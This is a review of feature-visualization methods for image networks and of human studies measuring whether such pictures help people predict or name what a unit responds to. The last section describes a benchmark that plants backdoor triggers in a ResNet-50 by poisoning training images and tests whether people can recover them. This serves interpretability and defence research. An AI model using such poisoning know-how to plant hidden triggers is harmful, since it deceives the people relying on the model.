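The first user study had 58 volunteers and three parts. In the first part, volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's picture of a class matched the class name, for ten classes. In the second, they rated how well pictures of ten hidden neurons matched the photographs that activate those neurons most. Görgün and colleagues report that in both parts VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods.

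In the third part, volunteers described each of nine pictures in a word or short phrase without seeing the class name. Each volunteer chose one of three sets of questions. For any given class, each set showed a picture made by a different method. A text network then measured how similar each description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 above MACO's and DeepInversion's. The weakest 5 per cent of descriptions scored near 0.5 for VITAL, against 0.25 for the other two.

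The third part is the most convincing, because nobody had told the volunteers what they should see. The second part favours VITAL because the method makes a picture resemble the patches that most activate a neuron, and the volunteers rated how closely it resembled such patches. A high rating confirms that the method did what it was built to do, but a collage of the same patches might also have been rated highly.

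The second study had 42 participants and used a prediction task from Zimmermann and colleagues. Participants looked at visualizations of a unit and predicted how covering part of a photograph would affect the unit's activation. They also rated their confidence, with 3 as the highest rating. The study used four output units and nine hidden units of ResNet-50.

| Method | Output units: correct | Confidence | Hidden units: correct | Confidence |
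|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 90.5% | 2.45 | 87.3% | 2.05 |
| MACO | 92.9% | 2.51 | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | – | – |
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.2% | 2.43 |

If each participant answered one question per method about output units, MACO's 92.9 per cent is 39 correct answers out of 42, only three fewer than VITAL's. Görgün and colleagues report no control group that answered without visualizations, so it is unclear how much any of them helped. The study weakly supports a ranking based mainly on the other results.

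### EnergyDPS: staying close to natural images at a given activation

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) start from the conflict between activation and naturalness. They look for a distribution of images, which gives every possible image a probability, rather than one best image. Among the distributions whose average activation is at least m, they seek the one closest to the distribution of natural images.

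Write p(x) for the probability of image x among natural images, q(x) for its probability in the new distribution and s(x) for the unit's activation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far q is from p:

KL(q‖p) = the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is the number that brings the average activation to m. The formula multiplies each natural image's original probability by a factor that grows with the image's activation.

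A short argument shows why this is the best choice. Call the solution q*, and let Z be the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. For any other distribution q,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) + β · (average activation under q) − log Z

The average activation must be at least m, so the last two terms add up to at least βm − log Z, which is the divergence of q* from p. The first term is never negative, so no distribution that reaches the required activation can be closer to natural images than q*.

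An invented example has only three kinds of image, with activations of 0, 2 and 4.

| β | Activation 0 | Activation 2 | Activation 4 | Average activation | KL from natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 1.66 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 3.62 | 3.67 |

Higher activation always moves the distribution further from natural images. Activation maximization is the extreme case, where only the highest peak of the distribution remains. Zhou and colleagues argue that when an image has many thousands of values, this peak can be very different from a typical image.

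The EnergyDPS method approximates p with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates what the finished image will be, runs the estimate through the network under study, and adjusts the image to raise the unit's activation. The result only approximates q*, because the exact adjustment would require a distribution that nobody can compute.

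Zhou and colleagues measured the trade-off for one sparse autoencoder feature with KID, a distance similar to FID. They compared sets of 2,000 images with images that the diffusion model had generated without guidance from the feature. Another unguided set scored best, with a distance of 0.32, but its average activation was only about 0.001. As the activation rose to 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2, the distance rose to 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7.

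In one comparison, researchers adjusted every method to reach about the same activation before comparing naturalness. They tested 100 random features of DINOv3, an image network, and set the target activation using the four photographs that activate each feature most. The average activations were 16.5 for MACO, 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 15.3 for DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt from which a diffusion model generates images that activate the unit.

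This matching prevents a method from making its images look more natural by ignoring the unit, but equal activation doesn't guarantee equal faithfulness. In their own experiment, Zhou and colleagues used CLIP to push images towards a description of a great white shark while keeping the feature's activation at about 16 to 18, and the content of the images changed greatly. A viewer could be looking mostly at the shark from the prompt and couldn't tell from the activation.

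### Image quality without a reference

With the activations matched, Zhou and colleagues scored the pictures with NRQM and QualiCLIP, which both estimate an image's quality from the image alone. NRQM was trained on people's ratings of photographs that software had enlarged, and QualiCLIP adapts CLIP to the task. Higher scores are better. Of the four pictorial criteria, these scores relate most closely to clear boundaries and fine detail, but they don't measure either one separately.

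| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 0.579 | 6.78 |
| EnergyDPS, diffusion model of faces | 0.479 | 6.74 |

MACO is better than DiffExplainer on one of the two scores and worse on the other. The text describes EnergyDPS as comparable to MACO on NRQM and better than DiffExplainer, but in the table EnergyDPS is much better than MACO and almost level with DiffExplainer.

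The last row shows that a sharp, natural-looking picture can earn good scores whether or not it represents the unit. Zhou and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on faces, for the same 100 features. Some of DINOv3's features seem to respond to candles, mesh and tennis, and a model of faces is a poor choice for these. Yet NRQM hardly changed, and both scores remained higher than MACO's.

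The MACO in this comparison may also differ from Fel and colleagues' method. Zhou and colleagues spell out the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describe a search over pixels instead of phases. If their program follows this description, its results provide little evidence about the original method.

### Can a model replace human raters?

Zhou and colleagues also asked four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, to rate the pictures. For each of the 100 features, a rater saw a grid of four pictures from one method, without the method's name. The rater described what the four had in common and scored how clearly they showed it, from 1 (not really visible) to 4 (very clear).

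| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The main results list human averages of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS. These match the averages for the first three people, apart from rounding. With all four people included, the averages are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, which puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer.

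All six raters ranked EnergyDPS first, so its lead doesn't depend on whether the raters are people or models. The order of the other two is much less certain. GPT-5.4 scored them almost equally, Gemini preferred MACO by a wide margin, and one of the four people disagreed with the other three. That person gave MACO an average of 1.02, with a score of 1 for at least 98 of the 100 features, while Person 1 gave the same pictures an average of 2.77.

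For every method, both models' averages fall within the range of the human averages. A model might therefore serve as one more rater when the difference between methods is large. But the averages don't show whether a model and a person would prefer the same picture of a particular feature. Two raters could both average 2.9 while disagreeing about most features, and someone choosing among several pictures of one unit would need raters who agree about individual features. Ratings from only four people also provide little to calibrate a model against.

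Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.4 alone to compare EnergyDPS pictures of 100 neurons with those of 100 sparse autoencoder features. Its ratings averaged 2.24 for the neurons and 2.90 for the features. This is consistent with the idea that better units give clearer pictures, but no person rated the neurons.

Zhou and colleagues also scored methods by how much raters' descriptions of a feature varied. They measured the variation with CLIP's text network and gave more weight to descriptions with higher ratings. The variation was lowest for EnergyDPS (0.251), followed by DiffExplainer (0.264) and MACO (0.292). Low variation means that raters saw the same thing, but the feature may respond to something else. For example, six people shown an image of unit 143 might all write "dog" when the unit responds to fur.

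### What the scores leave unmeasured

None of these scores directly measures the number of objects, the clarity of boundaries or the amount of irrelevant context. VITAL's matching procedure comes closest to measuring repetition, but it is part of the method, not an independent score. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) still calls robust metrics for interpretability a significant challenge, because the aim is human understanding.

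A researcher could test whether a score responds to one of these properties by changing only that property. They could paste a second copy of the object into a picture to test for object count, blur the outline to test for boundaries, and replace the background to test for context. If CLIP still classified the picture correctly after all three changes, its accuracy would not be evidence that a picture meets those criteria.

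The choice of scores also affects which method wins. MACO gives its images the average magnitudes of photographs, and Fel and colleagues judged it mainly by resemblance to photographs. VITAL matches activations to those of class photographs, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. EnergyDPS generates images with a model of photographs, and the automatic scores used to judge it measure how good an image looks. MACO won Fel and colleagues' comparison and lost clearly to the new method in each of the other two. The newer methods may be better, but each group chose the scores, ran the rival methods and decided which ones to include. A ranking would be more convincing if it came from people with no method of their own who fixed the scores and settings before they saw any images.

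## Do visualizations help people predict what a unit responds to?

Most tests of whether visualizations help people predict a unit's response use a forced choice. The participant looks at reference images for one unit, then at two new photographs, called queries, and picks the one they think activates the unit more. Someone who guesses at random will be right 50 per cent of the time on average.

A simple correction for guessing makes the results easier to interpret. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the others, the accuracy is

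a = k + (1 − k)/2

which gives k = 2a − 1. By this measure, someone with an accuracy of 80 per cent knew the answer in 60 per cent of the trials. Real participants also have hunches that are better than a guess, so k is only a rough guide.

### Photographs as references

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used this design to test the method of Olah and colleagues on channels of GoogLeNet. A trial in their main experiment had four steps:

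1. The screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. All 18 are synthetic, or all 18 are photographs.
2. Two queries appear in the middle. Of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, one query is among the 20 that activate the unit least, and the other ranks between 91st and 110th from the top.
3. The participant picks a query and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
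4. The screen shows the right answer, so participants can improve as they go.

Borowski and colleagues asked ten people familiar with convolutional networks to judge 45 units, 36 drawn at random from across the network and nine picked because they seemed easy to interpret. Accuracy was 82 ± 4 per cent with visualizations and 92 ± 2 per cent with photographs (± two standard errors), and close to chance without either. After correction for guessing, the share of trials in which participants knew the answer was 64 per cent with visualizations and 84 per cent with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Visualizations therefore help, but less than photographs, the study's simple baseline.

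Photographs again helped more than visualizations in a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units. With a single strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 64 ± 5 per cent for visualizations and 73 ± 4 per cent for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 72 ± 4 per cent for visualizations and 91 ± 3 per cent for photographs. People with no background in neural networks did as well as experts. In the first experiment, hand-picked units were only slightly easier than random ones, which reduces some of the concern that researchers publish only their most flattering examples.

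The comparison may seem unfair, because the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand how networks respond to natural images. This justifies using photographs as queries, but it doesn't show that photographs help people understand the unit better. If a unit's strongest photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, the strong query will probably show a dog with a ball too. A participant can then match the photographs without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog or the ball. A visualization that correctly showed only the ball would give the participant less to match.

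The synthetic reference images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization early enough to match the photographs' activation, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful. With this method, images that people can interpret activate units far more than any photograph does.

Some units were much easier than others. Units that all ten participants got right with both kinds of reference image seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes. Difficult units had very varied reference images, patterns that match no human concept, or a decisive feature as small as an eye. This fits the preference for coherent pictures, but it relies on ten answers per unit and on the researchers' impressions. Difficulty can also depend on the kind of reference image. For one unit in layer mixed4d, four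 of the ten participants were right with visualizations and nine with photographs, while for one in mixed5b these numbers were reversed. For a third unit, in mixed3a, the photographs clearly showed stripes in one direction, while the stripes in the visualizations seemed to run in random directions. Borowski and colleagues suspect that the diversity term contributes to such results.

### Covering part of a photograph

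In their 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues kept participants from simply matching whole photographs by using two copies of the same strongly activating photograph as the queries, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square was placed where it lowered the unit's activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

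This tests causal understanding because covering part of an image is an intervention, and someone who knows what causes a unit's activation should be able to predict the effect of that intervention. If a unit responds to a dog's eyes, covering the eyes should lower the activation more than covering the ears. Knowing only that the photographs that activate the unit most show dogs doesn't help, because both copies show the same dog. If visualizations separate causes from correlates, as Olah and colleagues claim, they should help people more than photographs do here.

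Fifty crowd workers saw each kind of reference, for 18 units of GoogLeNet. The two lead researchers also did the task, as experts.

| References | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Visualizations | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Visualizations and photographs | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs, blurred except for one patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

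(The abstract gives 68 per cent for crowd workers with visualizations.) All four kinds of reference helped about equally. Photographs lost their advantage, as one would expect if much of it came from matching whole scenes. But the new task is also much harder, which alone could shrink the difference. Using crowd workers didn't cause the loss, because photographs still did better when Zimmermann and colleagues gave crowd workers some of the original trials.

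Participants do only slightly better with references than without them. After correcting for guessing, they know the answer in 34 per cent of trials with references and 20 per cent without. Simple rules that don't depend on the unit do nearly as well. Before correcting for guessing, picking the copy in which the most prominent object is less hidden is right in 63 per cent of trials, and so is picking the copy whose square covers the area with less contrast.

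Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often participants agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the share of trials in which two people give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.33 among people who saw photographs and 0.14 among those who saw visualizations. If c is 0.5, pairs agreed in about 67 and 57 per cent of trials, respectively. People who saw no references agreed more (kappa 0.28) than those who saw visualizations. People evidently interpreted the visualizations differently from one another, although they were as accurate as those who saw photographs.

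Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, and it varied a lot between units. The choice of units and photographs might therefore explain why participants in the VITAL study did so much better on a similar task, even with pictures from the older method. Another limitation is that the square has a fixed size and shape, so it may cover only part of a feature or several features at once.

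### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Researchers had tuned the visualization method mainly on GoogLeNet, so the results might not hold for newer networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original forced-choice experiment with nine networks. The largest had 89 million parameters, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8 million, and two were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million. Larger networks might have been easier to interpret because they have more units and may not need to use one unit for several concepts. Networks trained on more data also make more humanlike decisions.

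The experiment covered 84 units per network, with 30 participants for each unit. To avoid favouring GoogLeNet, a program set the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit, using the largest value at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did.

None of the nine networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Accuracy with photographs was around 80 per cent for all nine. Accuracy with visualizations was lower for all seven networks that had them. The researchers found no visualization method for vision transformers that they considered sound. Units that were easy to interpret with photographs were not reliably easy with visualizations. The correlation between the two was 0.37 in GoogLeNet but only 0.11 in ResNet-50.

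Visualizations helped participants significantly more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the standard one. Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training also produces clearer visualizations, so clearer visualizations may be more predictive. However, the two networks have different units, and those of the adversarially trained network may be easier to understand. Even for that network, photographs were still much better references than visualizations.

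Zimmermann and colleagues then made the queries less extreme. In the standard task, both the references and the strong query came from the 200 photographs that activate the unit most, out of about 1.28 million. In the "medium" version, the strong query came from the 99th percentile, so about 13,000 photographs activate the unit more. For the two networks tested, accuracy with photographs as references dropped sharply at this level and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With visualizations as references, accuracy for ResNet-50 fell close to chance on harder queries, though the paper is inconsistent about which level these came from.

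The harder task may be unfair, because a photograph at the 95th percentile might activate the unit for a different reason from the top few. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that the activations of a sample of units have a single peak and fall away smoothly. But a unit that responds strongly to cats and somewhat less to cars could also have such a distribution, and pictures of cats would then not help people predict its response to a car. Whether or not the reasons differ, references drawn only from the extreme end show a small part of what the unit does.

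Zimmermann and colleagues published the answers as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), a dataset of more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. About 76,000 of the responses passed all the quality checks. The dataset also includes the confidence rating and response time for each response, and the images participants saw. They wanted to help others develop an automatic measure, since testing every unit of GoogLeNet with people would cost about $25,000.

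### A program in place of the participant

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), built such a measure, the Machine Interpretability Score. It relies on DreamSim, a network that estimates how similar two images look to people. Write E⁺ and E⁻ for the strongly and weakly activating references, and q⁺ and q⁻ for the two queries. The program simulates the participant's choice as follows:

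1. Compute s(q, E), the average similarity between a query q and the images in a set E.
2. For each query, compute how much more it resembles the strong references than the weak ones: Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).
3. Convert the difference between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly: p = σ((Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))/α), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
4. Average p over 20 pairs of queries for the same unit.

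The number α sets how decisive the program is. The researchers fitted it to 5 per cent of the units in IMI and got 0.16. The paper's formula multiplies by α, but then p could never exceed 0.66. Since the reported scores reach 0.99, the program presumably divides by α instead.

For example, suppose the strong query has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak query has 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ is 0.3 for the strong query and −0.1 for the weak one. Dividing the difference of 0.4 by 0.16 gives 2.5, so p is 0.92.

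The scores correlate well with human accuracy, at 0.80 across units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only 0.82, because the human figures are noisy, with about 30 answers per unit. When scores and accuracies are averaged over each network's units, the correlation is 0.98. The researchers also tested the score on units that nobody had judged before. They selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen ones, and worst on the low-scoring ones.

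The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. An exploratory test found no systematic difference between a network's own units and sparse autoencoder features, although earlier comparisons had suggested such features give clearer pictures.

A high score doesn't mean that a unit has learned something useful. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, because its units depend heavily on colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images and then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple patterns, which people find easy to recognize, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

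These results use photographs as references. An appendix also applies the score to visualizations, but the researchers warn that other kinds of reference may need different settings. If the score were used to compare visualization methods, it would probably share FID's bias towards pictures that resemble photographs, because DreamSim measures how similar the references and queries look.

### Right answers by elimination

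The formula for p also shows a weakness in the forced choice, which is that the program can choose correctly just by ruling out the weak query. Suppose the strong query is equally similar to both sets of references, so its Δ is 0, but the weak query looks like the weak references and has a Δ of −0.4. The difference is again 0.4, so p is again 0.92.

People use the same shortcut. Some participants told Borowski and colleagues that the choice was trivial whenever they could easily identify the weak query. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured the shortcut's effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which should reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. Participants were still right in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

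The baseline therefore differs between networks, and this can change a ranking. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80, but the transformer gained about 26 points over its baseline and ResNet-50 gained 23. Elimination may also have raised the 82 per cent accuracy that Borowski and colleagues found for visualizations, but it can't explain all of it, because their participants were still right 64 per cent of the time with one strong visualization and no weak references.

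### Locating and naming a feature

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out options. For each feature, participants saw a MACO visualization, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where in the photographs it was active. In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature. In the second, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

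The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, networks trained on very large image collections for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

To score a click, Colin and colleagues looked up the heatmap's value at that point and its percentile p among all the pixels. If m is the percentile of the heatmap's average value, the score is

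s = 0.5 · p/m if p is below m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

Clicking a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and clicking the most active pixel scores 1. If m is 0.7, clicking a pixel at the 85th percentile scores 0.75.

The naming task scores descriptions on plausibility and agreement. For plausibility, CLIP measures how well a description fits small crops around the most active point in each of the nine photographs. As a baseline, descriptions of other features would score 0.19 on average. For agreement, a text network measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. Both scores vary within a narrow range, so small differences matter.

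| Network | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Location scores in the table are percentages. ViT-B, which is about the same size as the foundation models, beat all four of them at both tasks. This agrees with the 2023 finding that newer and more capable networks aren't easier to interpret.

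The plausibility score can be high for a wrong name because CLIP compares words with photographs without measuring what the feature responds to. For example, "dog" could score well for a feature that responds to fur. Cropping reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The agreement score doesn't solve it either, because people can agree on the wrong name.

The study also doesn't show how much the feature visualizations contributed, because participants always saw them together with the photographs and heatmaps. Someone could have ignored the feature visualizations. Repeating the experiment without them would show whether they add anything.

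### Confident names and accurate names

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what to call them. The names they gave ranked second to last in plausibility. Across the six networks, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

Accuracy depended more on how concentrated a feature's activity was. Colin and colleagues measured this for a heatmap x with n pixels as

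H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if all pixels are equally active and 1 if only one is active. With 100 pixels, of which 25 are equally active and the rest are at zero, H is (10 − 5)/9, or about 0.56. Networks with more concentrated features had more plausible names (a correlation of 0.99), better locations (0.91) and more agreement (0.82).

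A viewer can see what to name when only a small area is active, but has to guess what the active areas have in common when the activity is spread over a whole scene. An obvious guess may still feel right, which might explain how people can be sure of a wrong name. Accuracy was also higher for networks that group things into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as closer to a spider than to grass. But with only six networks, and properties that may occur together, the correlations don't show which property matters.

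The way clicks were scored doesn't seem to have created the link with concentration. A random click scores 0.75 − 0.5m on average, which is 0.5 only if m is 0.5. Concentrated features usually have a higher m, since most pixels are below the average, so random clicks score lower on them (0.4 at an m of 0.7, for example). Participants still did better on networks with concentrated features.

In the forced-choice experiments, people's confidence predicted their accuracy less well with visualizations than with photographs. In the 2023 study, participants who saw photographs were right more often when they felt confident for almost all of the nine networks, but this held for at most two of the seven networks when they saw visualizations. Borowski and colleagues also asked people how intuitive the visualizations of three units were, and the ratings varied greatly around a neutral average. How clear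 a visualization seems is therefore weak evidence of what a person has learned from it. This also applies to the ratings in the studies of VITAL and EnergyDPS.

### Varying one property at a time

None of these experiments varies the four pictorial criteria one at a time. The three forced-choice experiments used only the method of Olah and colleagues. Studies that compare several methods don't isolate the effect of a single property either, because the methods differ in several properties at once.

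The blurred photographs in the 2021 experiment are the closest thing to a test of whether a simpler context helps people. Everything except the most important patch was blurred, so the surroundings could hardly mislead anyone, yet accuracy was 66 per cent, against 67 per cent for the ordinary photographs. This is slight evidence against the idea, but only for photographs, and blurring may also have removed context that the unit responds to.

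A direct experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose about 60 units, some that respond to objects and some that respond to textures or to an object in a particular setting. In a pilot study by Colin and colleagues, 60 units gave almost the same average as the full set of 80, and adding units improved the estimate more than collecting extra answers about each one.
2. Make 16 pictures of each unit, covering every combination of one object or several, a plain background or a natural one, a sharp outline or a blurred one, and full or reduced detail inside the object.
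3. Adjust the pictures so that all 16 activate the unit about equally. Otherwise a blurred picture might do badly only because it shows less of what the unit responds to.
4. Show each participant one picture per unit, without weak references, so that elimination is harder. Give another group no references at all.
5. Draw the queries from several levels of activation, and include pairs that distinguish between two readings of the picture. For unit 143, the dog-fur channel, one query could be the spoon that looks like fur and the other a dog with hardly any hair.
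6. Record the choice, the confidence and a short description of the unit.

A logistic model can then estimate the effect of each property:

log(P/(1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂C + b₃E + b₄D + u + v

P is the probability of a right answer. S, C, E and D are 1 if the picture has a single object, a simple context, clear edges and fine detail, respectively, and 0 if not. The terms u and v account for some units being easier and some participants being more skilled. If b₂ is positive, for example, a simple context makes a right answer more likely.

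The number of answers needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

answers. For 70 against 75 per cent, n is about 1,250, or 2,500 for both groups together. The same 2,500 answers serve all four comparisons, because every picture either has or lacks each property. At 40 trials per person, that is 63 people. The real number should be higher, since answers from one person or about one unit aren't independent. But it would still be modest next to the more than 1,900 people in the 2023 study.

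Researchers should also estimate the effects separately for each kind of unit. A plain background might raise accuracy for a unit that responds to wheels and lower it for one that responds to dogs on leashes. Averaging these effects could cancel them out, making it wrongly seem that the background doesn't matter.

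## Can people recover a feature that was planted on purpose?

Hidden units come with no labels, so when people name a unit after looking at pictures of it, there is usually no correct name to check theirs against. Nor can anyone mark a convincing picture of the unit right or wrong. Automatic methods have the same problem. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to describe neurons in words, compares its labels with those of a rival method, DEXTER. For one feature of an ImageNet classifier, DEXTER's label is "daisy" and LINE's is "ground beetle"; for another, they are "tractor" and "golfcart".

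Researchers can know what activates a unit if they train the network to respond to something they have chosen. For example, if they teach a classifier to label any photograph containing a fork as a cicada, they know that forks activate the cicada unit. Security researchers call this kind of planted association a trojan or backdoor, and they call whatever activates it the trigger. The test is whether a person who sees only the visualizations can identify the trigger.

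### Twelve triggers in one network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark on this idea in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 triggers of three kinds in a ResNet-50 by altering a few ImageNet images and training the network for two more passes through the dataset.

- For patch triggers, they pasted a small picture of a smiley, a clownfish, a green star or a strawberry into about one image in 3,000 and changed the label. They varied the patch's colours and faded its edges, so that the network couldn't simply learn to look for a sharp border.
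- For style triggers, they repainted about one image in 3,000 in the style of a jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain.
- For natural-feature triggers, they changed no pixels. They found photographs that already contained a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut, and relabelled about one image in 1,500 for each.

Half of the patch and style triggers work in any photograph. The others work only in photographs of one class. For example, the green star produces the label "orangutan" only in photographs of wallets. On new images, the patches changed the label as intended in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, the styles in 82 to 100 per cent and the natural features in 31 to 43 per cent.

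### The methods and the quiz

The benchmark compares nine ways of synthesizing or finding images. Four are feature visualizations in the usual sense, which maximize either the output unit of the affected class or ten hidden neurons that contribute to it. They build the image either from Fourier waves or with a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

The other five methods search for something that changes the label the network gives a photograph. TABOR, which comes from security research, searches for a change to the image and penalizes large changes. An adversarial patch is a square of pixels optimized to change the label wherever it is placed in a photograph. Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) are patches produced by an image generator. RFLA-Perturb adjusts the generator's internal activations to make one patch at a time, and RFLA-Gen retrains the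 generator to produce many. SNAFUE starts from such synthetic patches and searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce similar activations in a late layer. It discards any that the network already associates with the target class and keeps the ten that change the label most effectively.

Each method made 100 pictures per trigger, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten that best met the method's own objective, rather than choosing by eye. They then quizzed 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the pictures from all of them. For each trigger, participants looked at the pictures and picked the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind.

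| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, hidden neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, output unit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, hidden neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, output unit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
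| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

With eight options, the correction for guessing becomes k = (8a − 1)/7, so participants knew the answer to about 39 per cent of questions with the best single method. With the Fourier method, the one closest to *Feature Visualization*, they did no better than chance. They scored highest when they saw all nine sets of pictures, but the lead over RFLA-Perturb is too small to mean much.

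Recognition rates varied enormously between triggers, which the averages don't show. With RFLA-Gen, all 100 participants recognized the sandwich and only one recognized the fork. If everyone had guessed, a result that low would turn up less than once in 40,000 surveys, so the pictures must have steered people towards a wrong option. The same happened with the CPPN pictures of output units, from which nobody recognized the elephant skin or the wood grain, though 97 people recognized the smiley. Without the answer key, a researcher couldn't tell which of these confident readings to believe.

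Casper and colleagues also gave the quiz to CLIP. Its average confidence in the right option was between 6 and 21 per cent, depending on the method. They concluded that people are still the better judges. Confidence isn't quite the same as the share of right answers, but this is a poor result for a network that other researchers use to score whether visualizations are recognizable.

### Did the clearer pictures win?

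Nobody rated these pictures for a single object, simple context, clear boundaries or fine detail, so we can only compare types of method. On natural features, the three methods that draw with a generator or use real photographs did far better than the others. A small patch also leaves little room for surroundings. This seems to support the pictorial criteria.

The support is weaker than it looks because every trigger was something the general public would recognize, which favors methods that can draw only recognizable things. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, a later call for entries on the same benchmark, expects highly regularized images to help because people can interpret the triggers. Realism also did not help consistently. SNAFUE, which shows real photographs, scored lower than RFLA-Perturb, which shows synthetic patches.

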